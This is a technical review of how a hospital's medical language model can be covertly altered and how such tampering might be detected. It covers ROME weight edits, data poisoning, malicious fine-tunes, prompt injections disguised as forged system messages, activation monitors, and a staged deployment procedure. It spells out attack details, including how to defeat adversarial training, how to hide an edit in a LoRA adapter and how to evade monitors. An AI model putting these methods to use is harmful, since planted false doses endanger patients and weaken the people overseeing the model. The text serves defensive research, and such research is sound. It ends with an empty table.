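None of these papers makes this argument, but it follows from ROME's formula. If *C* has an inverse, the denominator (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is above zero for every nonzero key *k*, so the formula gives a new matrix for any original matrix *W* and any desired value *v_adv*. The change it makes to *W* depends on *W* only through the gap v_adv − Wk. If a defender's training changes *W*, the formula uses the new gap to compute a different edit, and the edited matrix still maps *k* to *v_adv*.

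In the two-dimensional insulin example, suppose training has changed the matrix to one with rows (5, 1) and (−2, 4). The key (1, 0) now gives (5, −2). To get the false value (0, 3), the attacker adds (−5, 5) to the first column. The new matrix has rows (0, 1) and (3, 4), and it turns the key into (0, 3) as before.

Training might also change the key, but the attacker can run the hardened model and record the new key. A key of zero would block the edit, but the layer would then contribute nothing about insulin, and the attacker could try another layer.

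Training the matrix therefore cannot remove the solution. But the formula guarantees only the layer's output, and the rest of the model still has to turn that output into the false answer. A defender could try to make the right value hard to find, or make the edit damage so many other answers that somebody notices.

The attacker finds the value by gradient descent through the later layers, and training could make those gradients misleading. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of protection often fails once the attacker changes a few settings. The model must also remain able to give the false answer in other contexts, because a useful medical model has to write "hypoglycemia" when someone asks about an insulin overdose. This doesn't prove that a suitable value exists at every layer. Hase and colleagues found that edits worked at nearly every layer, but their model had no such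 defence.

Training the model so that an edit damages its other answers seems more promising. If the keys for many drugs overlapped heavily, an edit to insulin would also spoil answers about other drugs, and testing the model on ordinary medical exam questions might reveal it. But updating the model correctly to match a new guideline would do the same damage, and the model might become worse at telling drugs apart. The defender would also need examples of what to resist, which are harder to supply for wrong doses, since every drug has countless ones, than for harmful requests, which fall into categories that a dataset can cover reasonably well.

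This argument is limited because someone who can write to every weight can turn any model into any other, so a solution is bound to exist. Security usually depends on how difficult an attack is, which the formula doesn't show. To find out, researchers could harden a model on true and false statements about some drugs, then use ROME at several layers to edit facts about those drugs and others. Comparing the model's free-form answers with those of an unhardened copy edited the same way would show whether hardening made the edits less successful or more damaging, and whether any protection extended to drugs outside the training set.

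Even if adversarial training worked, an attacker could get around it by replacing the hospital's model. Tamirisa and colleagues' attacker wants to recover something the developer has locked away, so has to start from the hardened model. An attacker who wants a hospital to give out a false dose can instead edit an unhardened copy of the same model and install that. To detect the swap, the hospital would have to notice that the file's hash had changed.

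## Do outside sources and clinicians catch the false answers?

A hospital that can't verify or repair its model can still check what the model writes, without access to the weights. It can compare each answer with a database of medical facts, make the model answer from retrieved guidelines, have a second model review the answer, or rely on the doctor who reads it. The database check caught about nine in ten harmful passages in its developers' test, but also flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

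### A poisoning attack that benchmarks missed

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, built the database check after poisoning their own models. They replaced a small share of the Pile, a public collection of text, with false medical articles, then trained models with 1.3 and 4 billion parameters on it. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the articles after the researchers told it that the examples would help fight misinformation.

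The smallest attack that had a significant effect replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with false text about vaccines, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. The attack took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, according to the paper, as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

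The rise is small, and it describes a general tendency in what the model wrote about vaccines. A ROME edit is much more precise, because it almost always changes the one answer the attacker chose. The poisoned models were also small and had no training as chat assistants. Carew, a physician who summarised the paper for other doctors, adds that all the results come from one training dataset. (An account by NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, describes attacks on popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but the paper's supplement describes only models that the team trained itself.)

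Goh and colleagues consider it impractical for experts to screen a whole training set, which is a good reason to check the model's answers instead. The same check can be used on an edited model because it needs only the text of the answers.

### How the knowledge-graph check works

A knowledge graph stores facts as triplets, each made of two concepts and the relation between them, such as "metformin / may treat / type 2 diabetes". Alber and colleagues' check has four steps:

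1. GPT-4 finds the medical phrases in an answer and writes the claims as triplets. Its instructions tell it to leave out vague terms such as "a medication".
2. A small language model called MedCPT turns each concept and relation into a vector, and the software finds the closest entries in the graph. "Lung cancer" can then match "lung carcinoma". If there is an exact match, the software ignores the others.
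3. The software looks up the matched triplet. It treats the claim as true if the graph contains the triplet and as false if it doesn't.
4. If the claim contains a negation, the software reverses the result. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" matches a triplet that is missing from the graph, so the software correctly treats the negated claim as true.

The graph, BIOS, comes from an algorithm that extracted relations from PubMed papers. Alber and colleagues used a reduced version with 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets.

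This should work well on the insulin edit. The false sentence becomes "insulin / may treat / hypoglycemia", which an accurate graph won't contain, and the answer's fluency or confidence doesn't affect the lookup.

Han and colleagues' other examples look harder to catch. A triplet has no place for the word "only", so the claim that beta-blockers are the only primary treatment for high blood pressure becomes "beta-blockers / may treat / hypertension", which is true. The false daily limit of 8,000 mg for acetaminophen isn't a relation between two concepts, and the relation types that Alber and colleagues list, such as "may treat" and "may cause", contain no numbers. The check would probably skip the limit or be as likely to flag the correct one as the false one.

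The check also can't detect what an answer leaves out. In a Stanford study of medical advice from language models, omissions accounted for 76.6% of the severely harmful errors, according to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*. An edit that makes a model favour one company's drug would often cause harm by making the model omit the better alternative.

### How many correct answers a ward would see flagged

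The check found 81.3% of false triplets and 91.9% of harmful passages. The rate for passages is probably higher because a passage usually contains several triplets, which gives the software several chances to find a problem. Precision for passages was 80.3%, so about one in five flagged passages was a false alarm.

A precision of 80.3% can still mean that the check flagged many of the harmless passages, because precision depends on how many of the test passages were harmful. That share, *p*, can be calculated from the published figures. The check caught 0.919*p* and missed 0.081*p*. At 80.3% precision, it also flagged harmless passages equal to 0.919*p* × 0.197/0.803, or about 0.225*p*, so its errors total about 0.306*p*. Accuracy was 78.1%, so errors made up 21.9% of all passages, which makes *p* about 71%. The other 29% of passages were harmless, and the check flagged about 56% of them.

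A working hospital model should give far fewer harmful answers than that. The table applies the same two rates, 91.9% and 56%, to 1,000 answers.

| Harmful answers per 1,000 | Harmful answers caught | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 715 (as in the test) | 657 | 161 | 80% |
| 100 | 92 | 508 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | 559 | 1.6% |
| 1 | About 1 | 564 | 0.2% |

If a ward's assistant gave 1,000 answers a week and 1% were harmful, staff would have to review about 570 flagged answers to find nine harmful ones. They would probably soon stop reading the flags. An edit that targets one drug could be closer to the last row, because most questions wouldn't mention that drug.

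The supplement also lists results labelled "Manual", which imply that the check flagged only 22% of harmless passages. The label may mean that people extracted the triplets or that they judged the passages. Even at that rate, the check would flag about 218 of the ward's correct answers in the same week.

Most of the false alarms probably come from gaps in the graph, since the software treats every missing fact as false. When Alber and colleagues tried the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a much larger collection of medical terms, it captured only about 11% of true relations. For example, it had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy. By the same calculation, the check flagged about 92% of harmless passages when it used UMLS. A newly approved drug would also cause false alarms in any graph that hadn't been updated to include it.

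### Leaving unknown claims unscored

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, handle missing facts differently. Their system, FAITH, leaves a claim unscored if it can't find both concepts in the graph. For the rest, it finds the shortest path between the two concepts and gives a score from −1 to 1. Long paths and paths through very general concepts lower the score. If the graph links the two concepts directly, the formula reduces to

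W = S × u,

where *S* measures how similar the graph's relation is in meaning to the claimed one, and *u* measures how closely the two relations are connected in the graph.

FAITH used a 2025 version of UMLS with more than 23 million relationships. Its scores correlated at 0.696 with the ratings of 20 British clinicians, higher than any other automated method in the comparison. It was worse at finding the specific mistake. When clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in an answer, FAITH identified it with a precision of 65% and a recall of 59%. The marked claim was among its five lowest-scoring claims 83.6% of the time, so a reviewer might need to read five claims to find one error.

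FAITH avoids many of the false alarms in Alber and colleagues' check, but it doesn't score falsehoods about drugs that aren't in the graph. It may also miss planted claims that reverse the truth, such as the claim that insulin treats hypoglycemia. Insulin can cause hypoglycemia, so a good graph links the two directly. To catch the error, FAITH would have to use *S* and *u* to detect that "causes" is the wrong relation for a claim about treatment.

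NYU Langone describes Alber and colleagues' check as fast, compatible with any model and easy to run on ordinary hardware. But the version they tested sent its text to GPT-4, which would defeat the purpose of hosting a model locally to protect patient data. A local model could probably do the extraction instead, because when Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with small open Llama models, the software extracted claims only slightly less well.

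### Retrieval from guidelines

*LLM Robustness Against Misinformation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2024) describes two benefits of retrieval. The retrieved text can override what the model learned in training, and the system can show the user where an answer came from.

A retrieved guideline may not correct an edited model's answer, because a ROME edit can take effect wherever the model reads the word "insulin", including in the guideline itself. The model then has a correct sentence in its prompt and a false association in its weights, and either could determine the answer. Xie and colleagues found that a Wikipedia summary can bring back a ROME-edited model's old answer, so a guideline may sometimes override an edit, but a hospital shouldn't rely on this.

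Alber and colleagues tested retrieval on their 4-billion-parameter model, whose training data was 0.001% poisoned. The software searched 23.5 million PubMed abstracts for the one closest to each prompt and placed it before the prompt. This did not significantly reduce harmful answers, and neither did an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine. But the model had not been trained to follow instructions or use supplied text, and the search returned only nine different abstracts. A chat model given the relevant page of a guideline might do much better.

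Retrieval also exposes the system to prompt injection through the web pages and clinical notes it reads. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes this as often a more pressing risk for such systems than poisoned training data.

The second benefit is more reliable if the hospital's software displays the guideline passage straight from the database, next to the answer. An edited model can't change that text, although it may affect which passage appears if it also writes the search query. The doctor still has to read the passage and notice that the answer differs from it.

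### A second model as judge

A second model can consider doses, exceptions and omissions, which don't fit into triplets. But it is doubtful how well it would do so, since GPT-4 missed nearly all the malicious answers that Yang, Jin and colleagues showed it.

A judge may also be too easy to persuade. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that claims of professional authority, agreement among several physicians and repeated pressure all affected models' medical decisions. A plausible but made-up opinion from a clinician could move a model from a correct decision to a wrong one. Those models were making decisions, not grading answers, but a judge is in a similar position when it reads a false answer with a convincing reason. The hospital could reduce this risk by having the judge answer the original question before it sees the answer it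 is grading, then comparing the two.

Using a second model to judge the answers wouldn't help if both models contain the same falsehood. Suppose a judge without the edit misses 10% of an edited model's false answers. If a hospital built both models from the same edited base, the judge might approve nearly all of those answers. Choosing a judge from another developer avoids an edit inherited from a shared base. It gives less protection against poisoned training data, because different developers may collect the same false articles from the web.

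### What physicians did with deliberately harmful advice

In many hospitals the last check is the doctor. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this check works in a randomised experiment with 225 physicians from 42 countries. The physicians made diagnostic and treatment decisions about anonymised cases in neurocritical care, a field they all knew well. Without knowing it, each of them used the same AI model in two conditions. In one, the model was instructed to steer the physician towards options that experts had agreed were correct, and in the other, towards options they had agreed were harmful.

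| Result | Helpful instructions | Harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

The adjusted difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the hostile assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering.

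Each physician worked in both conditions, so differences between doctors are unlikely to explain the result. The work is an October 2026 preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Hudes notes in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* that the study also used written cases, so no real patient was at risk.

### How much of this applies to an edited model

A doctor sees only the text, so the same sentence should be equally convincing whether the model was instructed to write it or one of its weight matrices was altered. The experiment is therefore good evidence that expertise alone doesn't protect doctors from well-written harmful advice.

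The 49% figure is probably too high for a single-fact edit. The hostile assistant had a goal for each targeted decision and could adapt its arguments during the conversation, whereas an edited model has only one false association and no plan. The edited model may also write something odd, or revert to the correct answer when the doctor mentions it. The malicious fine-tunes by Yang, Jin and colleagues are a closer match to the hostile assistant because they gave plausible reasons suited to each patient, although they weren't trained to argue with a doctor who disagreed.

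A single edit could, however, be harder to recognise as tampering, because a doctor who sees one false dose a month has almost no chance to notice a pattern. Physicians in the study by Barrit and colleagues had several chances, since it analysed 2,485 decisions, about 11 per physician.

Wrong advice can mislead doctors without any conversation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were right most of the time, as an edited model's answers are, and came with no supporting argument. Experience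 helped here, unlike in Barrit and colleagues' results, possibly because a category alone is easier to reject than a reasoned argument.

Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and about 70% did. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

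### Would other sources and colleagues correct the error?

Doctors can look up a dose, ask a colleague or call a pharmacist, so experiments that restrict this may exaggerate the danger of false answers. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, for example, researchers barred physicians from consulting textbooks, guidelines and websites between rounds, and acknowledged that this made the setting artificial.

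Experiments with written cases can't measure how often doctors check an assistant's answers against other sources during ordinary work, which is the important number. Carew, a doctor, uses medical AI tools to supplement traditional databases such as UpToDate and stays critical of the tools' answers, but one doctor's habits are weak evidence of what others do.

If physicians in Barrit and colleagues' experiment had checked a random half of their decisions against a reliable source and corrected every error they found, the harmful rate would still have been about 25%, down from 49%. In practice, doctors are more likely to check an answer that looks doubtful, but most of the misled physicians noticed nothing unusual. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to confirm independently, so doctors may also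 check less often when they most need to.

A pharmacist who reviews every prescription would probably catch a doubled dose of acetaminophen even if the doctor suspected nothing, but not a preference for one acceptable drug over another.

The second source may also be a language model. PPC Land reports that two-thirds of American physicians use these models in clinical practice and that one in five consults them for second opinions. A model from another developer is unlikely to contain the edit made to the hospital's model, but a colleague who asks the hospital's own assistant may get the same false answer.

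## What can cross-domain monitoring detect?

Cross-domain monitoring means testing and observing a model in many clinical and non-clinical subjects to find a change aimed at one of them. A doctor sees one answer at a time, so a single false dose looks like an ordinary mistake. A hospital could instead question the model regularly across subjects and look for answers that have changed.

Cross-domain monitoring is a proposal, and nobody seems to have published a standard procedure for it. *Has this Fact been Edited?* uses "cross-domain" differently, to mean training a detector on one edited model and applying it to a related fine-tuned model. Han and colleagues come closer by suggesting that a model should have to pass automated medical tests before a hospital accepts an update, and that users with clinical backgrounds should verify its quality, but they don't specify the tests.

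### A working version

A hospital could set up the monitoring in four steps:

1. Staff write a fixed bank of questions about each specialty, the drugs the hospital uses, their doses and their contraindications (the conditions in which a patient must not take them). They add questions on non-medical subjects such as money and law, and some harmful requests that the model should refuse.
2. On the day the hospital approves the model, software asks every question with random sampling switched off. It stores the full answers and, where possible, the probabilities behind them.
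3. The software asks the same questions after every change to the model or the server, and at regular intervals in between.
4. It compares each new answer with the stored answer to the same question, and a pharmacist or doctor reviews the ones that differ in meaning.

Someone also has to check the first set of answers against a reliable reference, because later tests only compare new answers with that set and would miss a falsehood that was already in the model when it was approved. The questions should go to the server that the doctors use, because a test copy on another machine won't contain an edit that someone made in the server's memory.

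Large banks of medical test questions already exist. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, by Feier, Kocaman and colleagues at John Snow Labs, which sells medical AI software, tested eleven models on 690 clinical scenarios in nine domains. The scenarios cover more than 150 subcategories, with an average of fewer than five scenarios per subcategory, and concentrate on adversarial and ethically difficult situations. A bank like this could reveal a general change in a model's behaviour, but it is far too small to check the dose of every drug.

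### Why the average score hides changes

If an update makes 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, the average score stays the same. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured how common this is by collecting 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. In a separate experiment, two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B differed in accuracy on school mathematics by only 0.58 percentage points, but 9.1% of the answers were right in the first version and wrong in the second, and 8.5% were the reverse.

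A formal test that two models are equivalent doesn't solve the problem. Singh calculates the number of questions needed to show that two accuracies differ by less than a chosen margin *m*:

n = (2.49 √p / m)²

Here *p* is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right. The constant 2.49 corresponds to a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the models equivalent when their true accuracies differ by the full margin, and an 80% chance of correctly declaring them equivalent when their true accuracies are equal. With *p* at 14%, a typical value for the general exam MMLU, a margin of two percentage points requires 2,164 questions. An attacker needs to change only one answer, but even 20,000 questions would only support a margin of about 0.66 points, which leaves room for a net loss of around 130 correct answers.

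The scoring software must also stay the same. When Singh changed the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, accuracy on the mathematics test rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the model's output was identical. A hospital that stores the full text can rescore old answers whenever it changes the rule.

### Telling an edit from a harmless update

Comparing answers one by one produces many false alarms, because harmless changes to a model also alter its answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) counted these changed answers, which it calls "flips", in compressed models. Accuracy usually stayed within two percentage points of the original, but 5% or more of the answers often changed, and in the worst case 13.6% did. At 5%, ordinary compression would flip 1,000 answers in a bank of 20,000 questions. If an attacker had also edited one fact, a reviewer would have to find the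 resulting flip among the others.

The hospital therefore needs to know how many flips to expect. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed decision models, measures this by running the uncompressed model again with the questions grouped and ordered differently. Any flips come from small numerical differences, so their number sets a noise floor for later comparisons.

The study also records two quantities that could help a hospital sort the flips. The margin is the gap in log-probability between the original model's first and second choices. A harmless update probably flips mostly answers with small margins, so reviewers could start with flips that had a large margin on approval day. The answer shift is half the sum of the absolute changes in the options' probabilities, and it can reveal a change that hasn't flipped the answer. Suppose a model gives 4,000 mg a probability of 90%, 8,000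 mg 5% and a third option 5%. If an update changes these to 60%, 35% and 5%, the shift is (0.30 + 0.30 + 0)/2 = 0.30, although 4,000 mg is still the first choice. The study didn't test either quantity on edited models.

How well the comparison works depends on why the test is run. If the hospital has changed nothing, few answers should flip, and a changed dose would be a strong sign that someone has altered the weights in memory, which a file hash can't detect. After a vendor's update, the hash is expected to change and isn't evidence of tampering, so the test bank matters more, but harmless flips are also most common then.

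### How likely a random sample is to find one fact

Suppose an attacker has altered one of the 20,000 medical facts that a hospital's model should know. If the hospital tests 1,000 of those facts at random, it has a 5% chance of testing the altered one.

An edit that damages neighbouring facts is easier to find. Suppose it also disturbs 20 related facts. The sample misses any particular fact with a probability of 0.95. It misses all 20 with a probability of about 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, so the chance of testing at least one of them is about 64%. Counting the altered fact as well raises this to 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66%. (The draws aren't quite independent, because the software doesn't pick the same fact twice, but this barely affects the result.)

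| Facts tested at random | Chance of testing the altered fact | Chance of testing it or one of 20 disturbed facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 66% |
| 2,700 | 13.5% | 95% |
| 5,000 | 25% | 99.8% |
| 19,000 | 95% | Almost 100% |

The right-hand column depends on the assumption that an edit disturbs 20 other facts, but nobody has measured this number for medical edits. A careful attacker would try to make it zero. If they succeed, a hospital has to test 95% of all facts to have a 95% chance of testing the altered one.

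If the altered fact isn't covered by the hospital's 1,000 questions, repeating them every week won't test it. A new random sample of 1,000 each week would have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of including the fact at least once in 12 weeks. If the hospital instead divided all 20,000 facts into 20 weekly sets, it would be certain to test the altered fact within 20 weeks, though patients could receive the false answer in the meantime.

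Asking about an edited fact also doesn't always produce the false answer. In the strict tests of ROME on Llama-3-8B, planted falsehoods appeared in only 49.1% of answers to reworded questions. At that rate, one question worded differently from the attacker's would miss the edit about half the time. Three different wordings would catch it 87% of the time (1 − 0.51³) if the results were independent. They probably aren't, because an edit that fails on one rewording may well fail on another.

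### Complete testing for the most dangerous facts

A 5% chance is far too low for facts that can kill a patient if the model gets them wrong. Every round should test the maximum dose and contraindications of every drug, with several wordings for each fact. Han and colleagues' examples include two falsehoods of this kind, the doubled acetaminophen limit and the claim that aspirin is safe for all children. The questions should be open, such as "What is the maximum daily dose?", because a question that includes the correct number can prompt an edited model to give the right answer.

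This seems feasible. A hospital with 2,000 drugs, five critical facts about each and three wordings per fact would need 30,000 questions. At two seconds per answer, a server would take about 17 hours to answer them one at a time, and much less if it answered many at once. Alternative drug names would add questions. Drug interactions are harder to cover because 2,000 drugs form almost two million pairs. The hospital would have to test a list of known dangerous combinations and accept less coverage of the rest.

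Some attacks, such as the malicious fine-tune that made GPT-4o recommend more ultrasound scans, involve no false fact that a question could check. To detect them, the bank should include a fixed set of patient notes, and the software should count how often the model recommends each drug and test. With 200 notes, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The attack nearly doubled the ultrasound rate, a change that would be unmistakable when compared with a stored result from the approved model. The same count could reveal a new preference for one company's drug.

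The hospital should keep the question bank secret. Otherwise an attacker could choose a fact that the questions don't cover, or keep adjusting an edit until the edited model passes.

### Which changes appear in other subjects

Questions outside medicine are most useful for detecting a harmful fine-tune, because of emergent misalignment. If a model gives harmful answers to 20% of open questions, the chance of seeing at least one in 20 questions is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. If the rate is 1%, the hospital would need about 300 questions for a 95% chance of seeing one. These calculations assume that the question bank includes the kind of question that the model answers harmfully.

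Harmful requests in the bank can reveal an edit that makes a model refuse less often. Han and colleagues edited one MLP layer of Llama-3-instruct to link sensitive topics such as crime to a compliant opening phrase. The share of harmful JailbreakBench requests that succeeded rose from 2% to 58%. A hospital would need very few such requests to notice a change that large.

A single false fact about a drug may have no visible effect outside medicine, but it can change other answers about the same drug or disease. After Han and colleagues planted the claim that aspirin treats cancer, the model used words such as "gene", "cell" and "chemotherapy" more often. The hospital would therefore use its time better by asking several open-ended questions about each important drug than by asking more questions about history or geography.

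An edit that takes effect only when a prompt contains a trigger can escape a test of all 20,000 facts, because the test questions are unlikely to contain the trigger. Searching for the trigger is impractical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a hospital would need 100,000 versions of one question to try every single-token trigger, and ten billion to try every pair. A better option is to sample real conversations, with suitable privacy protection, because a trigger must appear in real prompts before it can harm a patient. Reviewers would still have to recognise that the answer was wrong.

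### Reading the activations of a clinical model

Monitoring can also include the model's activations while it answers. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) translated these activations into plain language and searched the resulting text for signs of manipulation. Tianyu Han, Sven Nebelung, Jakob Nikolas Kather and Daniel Truhn worked on both this study and the original medical editing attack.

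The translation uses a natural-language autoencoder, a pair of models trained together. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short description. The second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone, so the verbalizer has to learn to include useful information. Hauke and colleagues used a published verbalizer to describe the activation for every token of an answer by Gemma-3-27B, taken at about two-thirds of the model's depth. Another language model then judged the combined descriptions without seeing the original prompt. It separately judged the answer under the same instructions.

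The researchers hid malicious instructions in 50 hospital discharge notes. One set told the model to write a cheerful summary that left out every diagnosis. The other told it to favour two drugs, nifedipine and aspirin, for high blood pressure and to present this as neutral advice. They disguised each instruction as an institutional style guide or as a system message forged with the markers that separate conversation turns.

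| Hidden instruction | Disguise | Flagged from activations | Flagged from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out diagnoses | Style guide | 98% | 4% |
| Leave out diagnoses | System message | 90% | 2% |
| Favour certain drugs | Style guide | 78% | 24% |
| Favour certain drugs | System message | 14% | 0% |

The result for omissions is impressive because omissions are hard to notice in a fluent answer. Two physicians who read a sample of the answers flagged almost none of the omissions either. The method also beat the answer check on 19 medical images with hidden text, catching 79% to 95% of the attacks.

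The attack in the last row of the table is the most worrying. It made the model recommend nifedipine in all 50 cases without mentioning any instruction, and the monitor caught only seven. With the style guide, the model often cited an "institutional prescribing note", which accounts for nearly all the detections from the answer. On Llama-3.3-70B, the monitor again caught nearly every omission, but it flagged the forged drug instruction in only 12% of cases, the same rate as for clean cases.

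For Gemma, the monitor flagged only one of the 50 clean notes in each task. With so few notes, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 10%. The judge's instructions also listed the types of attack in the experiment, including false reassurance and obedience to a concealed instruction, so the results don't show how well the judge would detect an unfamiliar type. Hauke and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer may describe its own knowledge instead of what is in the activation. The method is also slow, because the verbalizer has to write a description for every token of the answer.

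All of these attacks were prompt injections that left the weights unchanged. An injected instruction to hide or promote something may leave traces in the model's activations, but a model with an edited matrix has no such instruction in its prompt. Its activations might simply correspond to "insulin treats low blood sugar", which a judge looking for signs of manipulation could pass over as an ordinary medical statement. The covert drug recommendation seems the closest match to a factual edit, so 14% is probably a better guide than 98%.

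### Does a planted fact leave a trace?

Some evidence comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a model's activations distinguish false facts that researchers planted from facts the model learned normally. The researchers planted each falsehood with prompts, with AlphaEdit, or by fine-tuning on 40,000 artificial documents that treated it as true. One falsehood was that cakes bake best at 450°F rather than 350°F.

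They trained a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones, on ordinary statements of both kinds. They then applied it to the planted facts in Llama-3.3-70B. After the document fine-tune, the probe usually classified the falsehood as true and the original fact as false. The exceptions were mostly the most absurd claims, such as a false law of gravity. A hospital that relied on this kind of probe would therefore often be wrongly reassured that a falsehood was true.

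Slocum and colleagues got better results with a stricter probe. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama-3.1-8B, then trained the probe to separate the false facts from the planted true ones and 20 true facts the model had already learned. Each test used a subject they had left out of the probe's training. The probe identified most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all the invented events set after the model's original training and three of the five plausible ones set earlier. A false announcement of a new treatment guideline would resemble these events, so the probe might miss it too. The hospital would also need examples of planted falsehoods to train the probe.

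AlphaEdit left shallower changes. The edited models often failed to use the false fact in related tasks, and they stopped asserting it when challenged. A question bank could test for this by asking for a dose directly, then asking for a calculation that uses it, and then asking the model to find the error in a text containing the false dose. Contradictory answers would be a reason to investigate further. But the researchers had broken long false stories into many single-sentence edits, so a simple edit to one dose may behave differently. The test would also miss many of the falsehoods introduced by the document fine-tune. Those falsehoods usually survived direct challenges and a four-turn debate with another model.

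If the hospital has the original model, it can compare the two models' activations directly. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) did this for 33 fine-tuned models, including some trained on bad medical advice and others on false facts. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in their activations over the first few tokens. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote made the output resemble the training data, even in reply to unrelated prompts. An AI agent given these results identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models.

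This could help a hospital investigate a vendor's fine-tuned model, because a strong trace of one drug or of risky advice would not match a description of general medical training. However, mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, and an attacker could easily do the same. The method also seems poorly suited to detecting ROME edits, because it looks for differences on ordinary text, where ROME's formula keeps the change as small as possible.

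## Which defences belong at each stage of a hospital deployment?

Suppose a hospital downloads an open chat model with about 8 billion parameters, fine-tunes it on its discharge notes and runs it on its own server. Nobody seems to have published a complete procedure for protecting such a model from altered weights, but the hospital could assemble one from defences that researchers have proposed. It has to start early because several later checks need a clean copy of the original model.

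### Download

An engineer from the hospital's security team downloads the model and checks that its signature comes from the expected publisher. If the publisher doesn't sign its models, the engineer compares the file's hash with one from a second source. The hospital should stop the deployment if the signature or hash doesn't match, or if nobody can confirm the model's origin.

The engineer then stores the verified file where the people who run and fine-tune the model can read it but not change it. This copy makes most later investigations much easier. Verifying the file can't detect a falsehood that was already in the model when the publisher released it.

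### Local fine-tuning

The training data is the main risk during fine-tuning. Abtahi and colleagues name an audit of this data as the primary defence for clinical language models. A data steward could record who supplied each example and ask a clinician to read a random sample.

The value of the sample depends on how common the false examples are. If 100 of 1,000 are false, a clinician who reads 50 has a 99% chance of seeing at least one. If 100 of 100,000 are false, the chance falls to about 5%, and the clinician would have to read about 3,000 to raise it to 95%. The clinician also has to recognise the false example, and one unnecessary scan in a plausible note is easy to miss. If the steward can't explain a false example as an ordinary mistake, training should stop until the steward has traced its source.

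The hospital should train a LoRA adapter and keep it as a separate file. Someone other than the trainer can then add the adapter's update, *BA*, to the clean weight matrices and compare the result with the merged model. Any difference larger than rounding error is a reason to stop the deployment, because someone may have edited the merged model.

An attacker could hide the edit in the adapter instead. Adding a ROME edit to a rank-16 adapter normally raises its rank to 17, which a reviewer could notice. But the attacker could compress the result back to rank 16, probably with little loss, and the comparison would not reveal the edit.

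### Acceptance

Software runs the hospital's question bank through both the fine-tuned model and the clean original, and a pharmacist checks the answers about doses and contraindications against a reliable reference.

A model this small will probably get some doses wrong without any attack, so rejecting it for any wrong dose would be too strict. If the model makes the same mistake before and after fine-tuning, the hospital can block it from answering that question and show the reference text instead. If only the fine-tuned version is wrong, the release should wait until someone has found out why. An edit with a trigger or a false fact that the question bank doesn't cover can still pass. Once the pharmacist and the responsible clinicians approve the model, the engineer records its hash and stores its answers.

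### Daily use

The system administrator sets the server to refuse any file whose hash doesn't match the approved one. The server also hashes the weights in memory every hour and sends the result to a second machine, which raises an alarm if the hash changes or no result arrives. Either alarm should take the server out of use. An intruder with full control of the server could still send the old hash while running altered weights.

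Pharmacists keep reviewing prescriptions. This is the only check at this stage that doesn't depend on the server, but it covers only advice that leads to a prescription.

### Updates

A new version of the model should go through all the earlier stages again, and so should any change to the server software, the chat template or the guideline database, since each can change the answers without changing the weights. The question bank now has a third set of answers for comparison, from the version in use.

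If a dose or contraindication has changed and no new guideline explains it, the pharmacist should reject the update. Otherwise the hospital can give the new version to a few users before everyone else. An edit already in the old version may cause no difference between the two versions' answers, so comparing them can't replace the check against a reference.

### A suspected incident

If a pharmacist reports that the assistant gave 8,000 mg as the daily limit for acetaminophen, doctors should stop using the assistant while the security team investigates. The team copies the server's memory before anyone restarts the machine, because a restart would erase an edit that exists only in memory. It also checks the hash of the model file on disk.

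Next, the team uses a separate machine, with random sampling off, to run the same prompt and any retrieved text through both the approved version and the clean original. Comparing the outputs suggests where to look for the problem.

| Hospital server | Approved version | Clean original | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
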